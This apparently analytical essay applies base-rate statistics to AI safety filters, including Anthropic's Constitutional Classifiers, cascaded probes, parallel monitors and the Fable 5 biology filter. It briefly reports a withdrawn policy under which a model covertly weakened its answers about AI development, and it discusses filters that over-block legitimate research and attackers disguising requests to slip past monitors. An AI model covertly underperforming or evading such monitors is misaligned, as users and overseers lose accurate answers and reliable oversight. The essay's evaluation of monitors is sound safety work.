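A model's measured precision and recall fall when staff prevent suicide attempts among the patients it flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients would attempt suicide without extra help. A model flags 500 patients, including 50 of the 100, so its precision is 10% and its recall is 50%. If staff contact everyone flagged and prevent 48 of the 50 attempts, the records will contain two attempts among the flagged patients and 50 among the rest. The model's measured precision is then 0.4% and its measured recall is about 4%.

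Retraining on these records could be dangerous. The flagged patients now have an attempt rate of 0.4%, compared with 0.53% for everyone else, so a new model might rank the patients in most danger below average. If staff then stopped contacting them, the attempts would return. Even the first model learned from patients who were already receiving some care, so it estimates the risk under that care rather than the risk without it.

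The posterior probability η and the Bayes error therefore depend on what people do with the predictions. A clinic can record who received help, but to measure the effect of that help it also needs comparable patients who did not receive it. When staff cannot contact everyone, they could choose whom to contact at random among patients with similar scores, then compare outcomes. The comparison is harder for a filter that blocks a chatbot's reply, because nobody finds out what the user would have done with the answer.

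## Filters for weapons-related outputs in production

A developer can measure how often a weapons filter blocks something, but it can't check the filter against later outcomes the way a clinic can check a suicide model against its records. Dividing a rough base rate by the block rate gives a rough upper limit on the filter's precision.

The best-documented example is Constitutional Classifiers, a family of filters that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, developed against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, it allows a model to explain high-school chemistry but not to help purify restricted chemicals. A language model then generated examples of allowed and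 blocked content, which the researchers used to train two classifiers. One reads users' messages, and the other reads the chatbot's reply as it appears and can stop it partway through.

### Two flag rates

The flag rate is the share of all cases that a monitor flags, rightly or wrongly. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chatbot. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this increase was not statistically significant. But if Anthropic ran the chatbot with and without the classifiers on the same conversations, the classifiers could only have added refusals. Allowing for sampling error, the increase would then be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points, which excludes zero.

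*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer system flagged 0.05% of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a month-long trial that began in December 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as an 87% drop from the original system's rate, but the two rates are not comparable because they come from different filters, models and samples. When Cunningham and colleagues ran a version of the earlier design themselves, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. By that comparison, refusals fell by about a third. The additional computing needed fell further, to 3.5% of what the earlier design required.

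A flag rate also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Sharma and colleagues tuned an early prototype to let very little through, and it refused about 44% of traffic. An improved version for the same four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74%.

Anthropic's post describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. False refusals can't outnumber total refusals, so the paper's figure puts the false positive rate at about 0.05% or less, without any need to label queries. The refusal rate doesn't measure recall, because a filter that refused one query in 2,000 at random would have the same rate.

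### A ceiling on precision

Write F for the flag rate. The share of all cases that are both harmful and flagged is π × recall, so

precision = π × recall / F ≤ π / F

because recall cannot exceed 1. If one exchange in a million is harmful and the filter flags 0.05% of them, precision is at most 0.2%. The filter flags 500 exchanges in every million, and only one of them can be a correct flag. With a recall of 60%, about one flag in 830 would be right.

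| Base rate | Highest precision at a 0.38% flag rate | Highest precision at a 0.05% flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.6% | 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.26% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.026% | 0.2% |

An outsider who knows the flag rate and has a rough idea of the base rate can calculate the largest possible share of flags that are correct. The calculation follows the first section's base-rate arithmetic but doesn't require estimates of recall or the false positive rate. If the filter flags 0.05% of exchanges, at least one exchange in 4,000 must be harmful for half of the flags to be correct.

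The filter makes more mistakes than a trivial classifier whenever its flag rate is more than twice the base rate. By the comparison of harms in the first section, a filter with perfect recall is still worth running when one exchange in a million is harmful, provided a miss does more than 499 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked reply. With 10% recall, a miss must do about 5,000 times as much harm. Both figures assume that blocking the reply prevents the harm.

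### How rare harmful exchanges are

Developers publish few base rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has some for conversations about mental health:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

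The rates for users are three to seven times those for messages, so a monitor that judges users faces a less rare class than one that judges messages. (In the first row the definitions also differ, since the figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent.)

OpenAI warns that the estimates may change substantially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change, and that it must accept some false positives to achieve useful recall. Small differences in the false positive rate can greatly change the estimated base rate. Suppose a detector with 80% recall flags 0.05% of messages. The true base rate is 0.05% if the false positive rate is 0.01%, but only about 0.0125% if it is 0.04%. OpenAI's post gives neither recall nor a false positive rate. Expert labels would also leave some uncertainty, because the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies to such conversations agreed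 with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that the filters had not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate them. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search all 133 million exchanges for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

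A count of zero still gives an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no cases among n exchanges is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. If the search had missed nothing, clear misuse among these contractors would be rarer than about one in 44 million exchanges, at 95% confidence. If the search missed half of the cases, the limit would be one in 22 million.

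The base rate also depends heavily on what counts as harmful. If every flagged transcript contained harmful biology, the rate of harmful content was about nine per million exchanges, but nobody found a user who clearly meant harm. Nearly 95% of the flagged transcripts came from people testing the models or working for Anthropic.

Contractors' behavior is a poor guide to customers' behavior. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported on another Anthropic document, which describes unnamed actors who tried to use the company's models for research that could have led to biological weapons. The rate among customers is therefore not zero, but we cannot calculate it from a list of incidents without the total number of exchanges. The one-in-a-million rate used here is an assumption, so developers should check their conclusions against several rows of the precision table.

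### Cascades

Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a cascade, in which a lighter classifier screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In their first cascade, the screening classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and sent it about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of the total.

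The production system replaces the first stage with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers inside Claude as it processes the conversation. Claude computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that such probes perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they are applied to. In the December trial, the probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combined its own score with the probe's. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 went to the second stage and 500 ended in a refusal, so users saw no refusal in about 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged.

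The same design works for searching past transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage search for cases in which models under test had reached the open internet. The first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for closer review.

A cascade cannot catch harmful exchanges that its first stage misses. If a probe escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second classifier blocks 95% of those, overall recall is 93%, and no improvement to the second classifier can raise it above 98%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of their known harmful examples.

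A cascade cannot beat the limit set by all its inputs together. Every cascade is one rule for using those inputs, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best rule has at least as much recall at the same false positive rate. At best, the cascade matches that rule at lower cost. The probe does not change the limit, because it reads Claude's internal activations, which Claude computes from the text of the conversation. If the second classifier reads the same text, the probe adds no new information about the exchange but makes the existing information easier to use. Any improvement from the probe is therefore a reduction in reducible error.

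How a developer divides the inputs between classifiers can also affect accuracy. In the 2025 system, one classifier processed the user's message and the other processed the reply, so neither had both as input. Some replies look harmless alone but harmful next to the question they answer, and combining the two classifiers' outputs cannot fully correct for this. The 2026 system uses a classifier that processes the message and reply together.

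A developer needs information from outside the exchange to lower the Bayes error. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that OpenAI expected creating a biological weapon to take weeks or months of work with an AI system. The company therefore looks for patterns of prolonged malicious use instead of trying to block every potentially dangerous question.

### Monitors in parallel

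A developer can also run several monitors in parallel and block a reply if any of them flags it. This raises both recall and the false positive rate. Seven monitors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless cases will together flag up to 7% of them, or 6.8% if their errors are independent. A fair comparison with a single monitor therefore has to hold the total false positive rate fixed.

Karne (2026) ran this test in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, using seven monitors on 344 harmful requests. Gemma-4-31B, an open language model, had answered each request in at least one version.

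| Monitors | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Best single monitor | 1% | 153 |
| The same monitor, looser threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| Best pair, flagging if either does | 1.8% | 108 |
| All seven together | 1% | 184 |

The pair's apparent gain came almost entirely from its extra false alarms. When Karne held total false alarms at 1%, flagging a request whenever either monitor flagged it did not beat the best single monitor for any pair. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133 requests.

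Cunningham and colleagues had much more success with averaging. At a fixed refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the probe and a small classifier together let through far fewer harmful replies than either did alone. They chose the weights on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well. The difference probably comes from how much the monitors' mistakes overlap. Karne found that 15 of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than independent monitors would. By contrast, the small classifier's scores were less correlated with the probe's than with those of another external classifier. A second monitor is worth adding if it catches different cases, and a developer can check that before deploying it.

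Requiring several alarms before acting reduces false flags, but by less than most people would expect. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system with 1,000 indicators, each of which matches an innocent person 0.5% of the time. An innocent person matches five indicators on average, but among a million innocent people, about 226 match at least 15. Raising the requirement from 15 to 20 matches would leave fewer than one false alert on average, but the system would miss more of the people it is meant to find.

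### The dispute over chemistry questions

Sharma and colleagues also tested their chemistry filter on exam questions. It wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder graduate-level test. They suggest that judging complex technical text may take more understanding of the subject than the classifier has. When they compared classifiers of several sizes, with robustness to misuse held at 20%, the larger ones generally flagged fewer harmless questions. From this they conclude that the false positives are mainly a "capability limitation" that larger classifiers can address, not a fundamental limit.

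The comparison is good evidence that some of the error was reducible. The larger classifiers raised fewer false alarms on the same questions at the same detection rate, so the smaller ones' extra false alarms cannot have come from the Bayes error. A chemist who knew the constitution could probably also recognize most of the GPQA questions as harmless. Language models made similar errors on leaked data in the experiment with a known optimum, where a more specific instruction removed most of the error.

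It is less clear how far the improvement would go. A deployed filter has to detect much more than 20% of misuse, and false positives may fall more slowly with size at a higher detection rate. A downward trend over a few sizes could also level off well above zero. Because the exam questions are all harmless, a classifier could score perfectly by learning to recognise exam questions, without getting better at telling a chemist's request from a weapon maker's.

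The definition of "harmful" matters more than any of this. If it means that the text breaks the constitution, the label depends on the content, and a sufficiently capable reader should get nearly every case right. If it means that someone goes on to build a weapon, even a larger classifier cannot separate identical queries that lead to different outcomes. As Wybitul points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), the same query can be harmless or harmful depending on who made it and why. The scaling result supports Anthropic's view under the first definition but is irrelevant under the second.

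Real chemistry questions fall between exam questions and ordinary chat. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude refused 3.6% without any filter. The classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals on general traffic. An average over all traffic can hide such a difference. If a group sends 1% of all exchanges and 5% of those are flagged, the overall flag rate is only 0.05% when nobody else's are flagged. In a separate comparison, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than external classifiers did. A flag rate for each field of work would be more useful to a laboratory than the overall rate.

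### Recall where it matters

Developers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, which averages its performance over every false positive rate, including many that no filter could use. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports both AUROC and recall at a 1% false positive rate. Three of the detectors in the table read the internal activations of small language models, and their results are averages over 12 models. The fourth is ShieldGemma, a public safety classifier. The last two columns show the recall of a pair of bell curves with the same AUROC.

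| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% | Bell curves at 1% | Bell curves at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised direction | 0.982 | 80% | 74% | 37% |
| Difference of means | 0.975 | 71% | 67% | 30% |
| Angle from a direction | 0.962 | 61% | 57% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.94 | 30% | 45% | 14% |

A classifier with an AUROC of 0.962 had a recall of only 61%. The bell curves suggest that this is normal for such an AUROC, and that recall would be much lower still at the lower false positive rates of a production filter. ShieldGemma's result shows that the curves are only a rough guide, so a developer should measure recall at the threshold it intends to use.

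The choice of harmful test cases matters as much as the threshold. Chatbots refuse many harmful requests without a filter, so a filter adds nothing by catching those. Karne sampled eight replies from Gemma to each of 647 harmful requests and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. Gemma answered 340 requests and refused 307 in the version of the test set it answered most often. The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate for four text-based monitors.

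| Monitor | Requests the model refused | Requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |

According to Karne, the model and the monitors respond to the same cues in a request's wording, so they tend to miss the same requests. At least some of this error is reducible. Further training on more varied examples raised the share of answered requests that Qwen3Guard caught from 24% to 89%, but it also added some false positives on harmless text.

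*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) treats a model's refusals as a detector and compares them with monitors at the same false alarm rate. Across 15 models, monitors that read the model's internal state just before it replied caught 44% of harmful prompts, while refusals caught 32%. But the gain closely followed the model's decision to refuse, and part of it came from evasive replies that the paper's automatic check had wrongly counted as answers.

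A gain measured this way can also understate what the monitor adds, because every harmful prompt that the model refuses and the monitor misses counts against the monitor. Suppose a model refuses 32% of harmful prompts, and a monitor catches 90% of those and 22% of the rest. The monitor catches 44% in total, a gain of 12 percentage points, but it catches 15 points' worth of prompts that the model would have answered. In their chemistry test, Sharma and colleagues counted as false positives only the refusals that the classifiers added to Claude's own. Recall should likewise count only the harmful prompts that the monitor catches and the model would have answered.

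### How many cases a test needs

If a monitor makes no errors on n test cases, the 3/n rule puts its error rate below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A monitor that catches all of 300 harmful test cases therefore has a miss rate below about 1%. One that raises no false flags on 5,000 harmless conversations has a false positive rate below about 0.06%, so the test is slightly too small to confirm a rate of 0.05%. Estimating a rate of 0.05% to within a tenth of its value takes about 770,000 conversations.

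Live traffic can supply the harmless cases but few harmful ones. If reviewers read 1,500 flagged exchanges from a filter with a 0.05% flag rate and find none harmful, its precision is below 0.2%, so it stops fewer than one harmful exchange per million exchanges in total. To show that it also misses fewer than one per million, reviewers would have to read three million unflagged exchanges and find none harmful. With a two-stage cascade, they can sample from the 5.45% of traffic that the first stage escalated and the second stage passed. Finding no harmful exchanges in a sample of about 164,000 would show that the second stage misses fewer than one per million of all exchanges, but it would not cover harmful exchanges that the first stage missed.

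Tests of how well filters resist determined misuse involve many attempts but very few failures. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 serious failures in 695,000 test queries for the earlier design and one in 198,000 for the production system, a drop from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand queries. If the two designs were equally strong, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the production system about 15% of the time. Differences in the testers' skill add to the uncertainty. The production system may well be stronger, but these counts are weak evidence of how much.

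*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) shows how to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee on its false alarm rate. The developer collects conversations known to be safe, estimates the false alarm rate at each threshold with an allowance for sampling error, and picks the most sensitive threshold whose estimate stays below the chosen limit. For a limit of 0.05%, this takes at least 2,000 safe conversations if the guarantee only has to hold on average, and about 6,000 if it has to hold with 95% confidence. One of the paper's experiments used limits from 5% to 50%, which are at least 100 times Anthropic's flag rate.

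A monitor with such a guarantee on false alarms can still miss harmful replies. Schirmer and colleagues' method detected nearly all of the harmful replies in one dataset when it used a classifier trained for the task, but it never reached 80% on another dataset with a general-purpose classifier. The guarantee also assumes that future conversations resemble the ones in the test. People change what they write in response to a filter, which changes the distribution, so no fixed Bayes error applies. Accordingly, in a report on safeguards, Anthropic expects their effectiveness to shift over time.

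## The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's earlier filters blocked a narrow range of requests about biological weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it extended the block to most requests about biology and chemistry. This affected people who only wanted help with their own lab results, whose requests a better classifier could allow. It also affected researchers whose requests can be word for word the same as an attacker's, and no classifier can tell those apart from the text alone.

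### Six months of revisions

Anthropic said it no longer trusted the narrow filter because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, models of Fable 5's class, with no specific training for the task, beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of an adeno-associated virus's shell. Gene therapies use this virus to carry genes into cells, but somebody designing a dangerous virus could use the same predictive skill.

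When the filter flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. This was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and later Opus 5. Anthropic calls the switch a fallback and tells users when it happens. At launch, fewer than 5% of sessions included a fallback. That figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that the narrower filter refused, because it also covers cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and because a session can contain many exchanges.

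Rerouting questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity soon drew a backlash, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, described anger that was mostly about a different policy, under which the model would weaken its answers about AI development without telling the user. Anthropic dropped that policy within about a day. The biology filter was visible to users, but Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, also called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

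Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that on 7 August a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now reach Fable 5. Complaints continued, however, and The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quoted an observer who joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use Fable 5 for their work.

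Anthropic chose to verify professional users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, announced the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. They could use Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards designed for professional research. Only a set of US organisations had access to it then. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life-science researchers can now apply for access to the newest version. The public version, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model with the filters on.

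Anthropic stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public at the end of November, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had already released Fable 5.2. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), made further releases depend on better filters against misuse.

### What the text leaves out

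To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A request for help with that step could come from a pharmacologist or a poisoner. Anthropic uses the drug as an example of why filtering is difficult. Live vaccines raise the same problem, because their makers have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against.

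ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which somebody asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The project would have altered the virus's ability to spread and to evade the immune system. Anthropic blocked the request, while accepting that such research could lead to better vaccines as well as to a more dangerous virus. Even a virologist who read the whole application might not know which of these the applicant wanted, and the applicant might not know how other people would later use the results.

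Anthropic writes that in security work, a legitimate request differs from a harmful one in its context, meaning who makes it and whether they have permission. A company may hire someone to break into its own network, and that person will use the same methods as a criminal. A developer can at least ask them for proof that the network's owner agreed. A biology project has no single owner whose permission would show that a request is legitimate, although a biosafety committee may have approved some of the experiments.

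One of the company's security rules depends on what other models can do, which is even further removed from the text of a request. Fable 5's filter was supposed to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models could not find. If a competitor releases a better model, the same request can become acceptable.

Some requests reveal their purpose, and a good classifier should catch those. Attackers who know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research are harder to catch. The better they do this, the closer the total variation distance between their requests and researchers' requests gets to zero.

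### Ten thousand identical requests

Suppose 10,000 people send the same request about a virus, and one of them is planning an attack. Based on the text alone, η is 1 in 10,000 for every request. To minimize expected harm, the filter should block all of them if answering the attacker is more than 9,999 times as bad as blocking a legitimate user, and none of them otherwise. Blocking a random half would never be better than the better of these two options.

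Suppose the developer also checks who the users are, and the check passes 95% of legitimate users and 1% of attackers. The table gives the expected numbers.

| Group | Legitimate users | Attackers | Risk per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9,999 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Passed the check | 9,499 | 0.01 | about 1 in 950,000 |
| Did not pass | 500 | 0.99 | about 1 in 500 |

The developer can now answer the people who passed the check and block everyone else. If answering an attacker is 50,000 times as bad as blocking a legitimate user, this policy does 90% less harm than blocking everyone. Blocking everyone blocks 9,999 legitimate users. Answering only the people who passed blocks 500 legitimate users and lets through 0.01 attackers on average, which is as bad as blocking another 500 legitimate users. This policy is the best one whenever answering an attacker is between about 505 and 950,000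 times as bad as blocking a legitimate user.

This improvement does not change the ordinary Bayes error, E*, which stays at 1 in 10,000. Even a person who fails the check is far more likely to be harmless than harmful, so the rule with the fewest mistakes still flags nobody. The lowest possible balanced error rate, however, falls from 50% to 3%.

The result depends heavily on the share of attackers who pass the check, which is also the hardest number to measure. If 20% passed, the risk among verified users would be about 1 in 47,500. At the same cost ratio of 50,000, blocking everyone would again be slightly better than relying on the check.

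According to a 2025 Anthropic report, staff vetted users for exemptions from the company's earlier classifiers by checking whether the user's organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its information. These checks should stop most lone attackers, and good security makes it harder for outsiders to steal a verified account. The checks may work less well against a government programme that employs real scientists at a real institute. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes.

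A check also provides little information about people who haven't passed it if few legitimate users have had the chance to take it. Suppose only 10% of legitimate users are verified because the programme is new or limited to one country. The risk among everyone else is then about 1 in 9,100, close to the original 1 in 10,000. Being unverified is therefore little reason to suspect a biologist, but the developer also has no new reason to unblock their request.

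An account's earlier requests can also add information. Anthropic required customers to let it keep traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

### Dual-use biology and harmful biology

The August filter was built around a category of content, "dual-use biology", which its rules define. This category is a proxy class, an observable category that stands in for one defined by outcomes, here "requests that lead to harm". Biologists can label examples of the proxy class by reading them, so Anthropic can train a classifier on it and count the classifier's mistakes.

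A filter can perform well on the proxy class, dual-use biology, and still perform poorly on the class that matters, requests that would lead to harm. Suppose a million requests include 10,000 about dual-use biology, and one of those 10,000 would lead to harm. A filter that catches 99% of the dual-use requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others raises 10,890 flags. Its precision is 91% for dual-use biology but at most 1 in 10,890 for harm. A perfect dual-use classifier would raise the precision for harm only to 1 in 10,000, because it would still flag every dual-use request.

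For a classifier that makes no mistakes on the proxy class, two quantities determine its performance on harm:

- Its precision is the share of dual-use requests that lead to harm.
- Its recall is the share of harmful requests that count as dual-use.

Only a change in the category or the inputs can improve either of these, because neither is a property of the classifier. Widening the category can raise recall while lowering precision. If three in ten harmful projects could get the help they needed from requests that look like routine statistics or equipment repair, a perfect dual-use filter would catch at most 70% of them. Extending the category to all laboratory work might catch most of the rest, but would also block a lot of ordinary science.

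The fallback to Opus 5 further complicates the definition of harm. If Opus 5 would give an attacker equally useful help, sending the request to it prevents no harm. The filter's target is therefore the set of requests that would lead to harm if Fable 5 answered them but not if Opus 5 did. This set shrinks as the gap between the two models narrows, even if users send the same requests.

That gap can be small. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a given target, and that Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without its safeguards. Opus 5.5 also beat the previous restricted model, Mythos 5.1, which scored 79.1%. A single test can't show that the models are equally dangerous, and Opus 5.5 normally runs with its own safeguards. But a developer that relies on fallbacks has to retest the fallback model whenever it changes either model.

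### Outcomes nobody observes

Nobody can directly measure the filter's precision or recall for biology requests that led to harm, because Anthropic has no record of which requests those were. A clinic, by comparison, eventually learns from official records which of its patients died.

When the filter blocks a request, no one can observe what would have happened if Fable 5 had answered it. The user may get an answer from Opus 5, look the subject up elsewhere or give up. If no attack follows, the filter may have stopped an attacker, or the user may have been a student with no harmful intent. The clinic addressed this problem by contacting some patients at random and comparing outcomes. An AI developer could in principle answer a random sample of blocked requests, but collecting data this way would mean giving dangerous help to some unknown person. If 1 in 10,000 blocked requests were harmful,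 the developer would have to answer 10,000 of them to expect one harmful case.

Requests that Fable 5 answers do have outcomes, but those outcomes are almost as hard to find. A biological attack might take years to prepare, and Anthropic said at launch that it would delete the traffic on these models after 30 days in almost all cases, so the relevant conversation would probably be gone by the time of an attack. Even if investigators found it, they would have to work out whether the attack depended on the answer or the attackers could have managed with a textbook, another model or a skilled colleague.

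Some weaker labels are available. Anthropic's investigators identify accounts that appear to belong to malicious users, as in the chikungunya case, and a classifier could learn from their requests. But these are only the users whom investigators noticed, so the classifier may learn the habits of careless attackers and miss careful ones. A test on the same kind of cases would not reveal this problem.

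Anthropic can also test how much help its models could give. For Mythos 5.1, it used expert testers, automated evaluations and an exercise that paired PhD biologists with AI specialists. These tests provide evidence about how bad a missed request could be, but not about how many users would try to cause harm or which of their requests would matter.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, objects that the evidence is largely subjective. It recommends that outside experts verify the main claims, noting that Anthropic gave third parties a near-final version of the model to assess for several other risks but disclosed no such assessment for this one. Independent review would make the estimate of potential harm more credible, but it could not supply the missing data on outcomes.

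### What an 85% drop can mean

A developer can reduce the number of flags by building a better classifier, raising the threshold, or changing the definition of what it wants to catch. Anthropic probably did all three in August. It rewrote the constitution, retrained the classifier on new data, and published a diagram in which the boundary between allowed and blocked requests had moved towards the dangerous end.

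These changes affect safety very differently. Suppose a classifier gives harmless biology requests an average score of 0 and dual-use requests an average of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold at launch is 0. The table shows two ways to flag 85% fewer harmless requests. The numbers are invented because Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a miss rate for either version of its filter.

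| Version | Harmless requests flagged | Dual-use requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 50% | 0.13% |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| Better classifier, new threshold | 7.5% | 0.13% |

Users would notice the same improvement either way, but raising the threshold alone would make the filter miss about 44 times as many dual-use requests. The better classifier avoids this by increasing the gap between the two groups' average scores from 3 to 4.44.

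Changing the definition can hide misses completely. Suppose the launch rule was "block all biology", the new rule is "block dual-use research", and a perfect classifier enforces each. Flags may fall by 85% while the miss rate stays at zero, but Fable 5 now answers many requests that it used to pass on. If one of these requests leads to harm, a test based on the new rule will still count answering it as a correct decision.

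When Anthropic introduced Fable 5.1, it said its new cybersecurity filters blocked 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because the model was now allowed to search for software flaws. Some of the reduction therefore came from a change in the rules rather than better detection.

The company described the 85% figure for biology in August as the drop in all biology-related fallbacks, and in September as the drop in how often the filter fired on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions could imply different numbers of dual-use requests reaching Fable 5. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 fallbacks at launch were for dual-use requests. If fallbacks on the other 800 fell by 85% and the dual-use ones didn't change, 320 would remain, an overall drop of 68%. If all fallbacks fell by 85%, only 150 would remain, so at least 50 of the dual-use requests would now be getting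 through to Fable 5.

Both descriptions can be correct if dual-use requests were a very small share of the fallbacks. This is plausible, because far more people ask about symptoms than about virology. In that case, the launch filter mostly blocked people whom Anthropic never considered dangerous, and the August change removed much reducible error at little risk.

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. That is some evidence against a large rise in misses, but "generally" could describe a miss rate of 1% or 10%. The company could settle the question by running both classifiers on the same dual-use requests, including disguised ones, and publishing the miss rates under both the old and new rules. It could also raise the old classifier's threshold until that classifier flagged as few harmless requests as the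 new one. If the new classifier then caught more dual-use requests, the retraining had improved it.

Even a complete set of these results would describe only the proxy class. If the new filter still stops every request that would lead to harm, an 85% drop in flags makes each remaining flagged request 6.7 times as likely to be one of them. For example, if one flagged request in 100,000 would have led to harm before, one in 15,000 would now. The other flagged requests, which would not lead to harm, come mostly from professionals, and no amount of retraining on the same text can separate them from an attacker's.

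### How wide the margin should be

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. According to its description of the cybersecurity filter, a request must look very clearly safe to get through, and the company can widen or narrow the margin. It chose a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

The basic argument for a wide margin comes from the cost threshold. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else. If a miss could contribute to a catastrophe, the filter should flag even requests with a very small η. A margin also makes harmful requests harder to disguise. Changing a few words may be enough to get a request past the edge of the dual-use category, but making it look clearly harmless may require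 leaving out the details that make the answer useful.

The fallback strengthens this argument by making false flags less costly. Write g for what a legitimate user loses by getting the fallback model's answer instead of Fable 5's, and h for the extra harm an attacker could do with Fable 5's answer. The cost rule then says to use the fallback when

η > g / (g + h)

If the fallback model gives a legitimate user 80% of the benefit, g is a fifth of what it would be under a refusal. When h is much larger than g, the threshold also falls to about a fifth of its value under a refusal. For someone asking what a blood test means, Opus 5 may be almost as good as Fable 5, so g would be close to zero.

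For a researcher, g can be large. Anthropic reports that its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that 9 of 14 protein targets yielded strong drug candidates. In a later test, according to Anthropic, nearly half of Mythos 5.1's designs bound to their targets, compared with the field's typical 10% to 15%. Anthropic was testing its own products, but if the results are even roughly right, the filter withholds the model from the people who would benefit most from it. Patients waiting for a treatment also lose some of that benefit, although they never see a fallback themselves.

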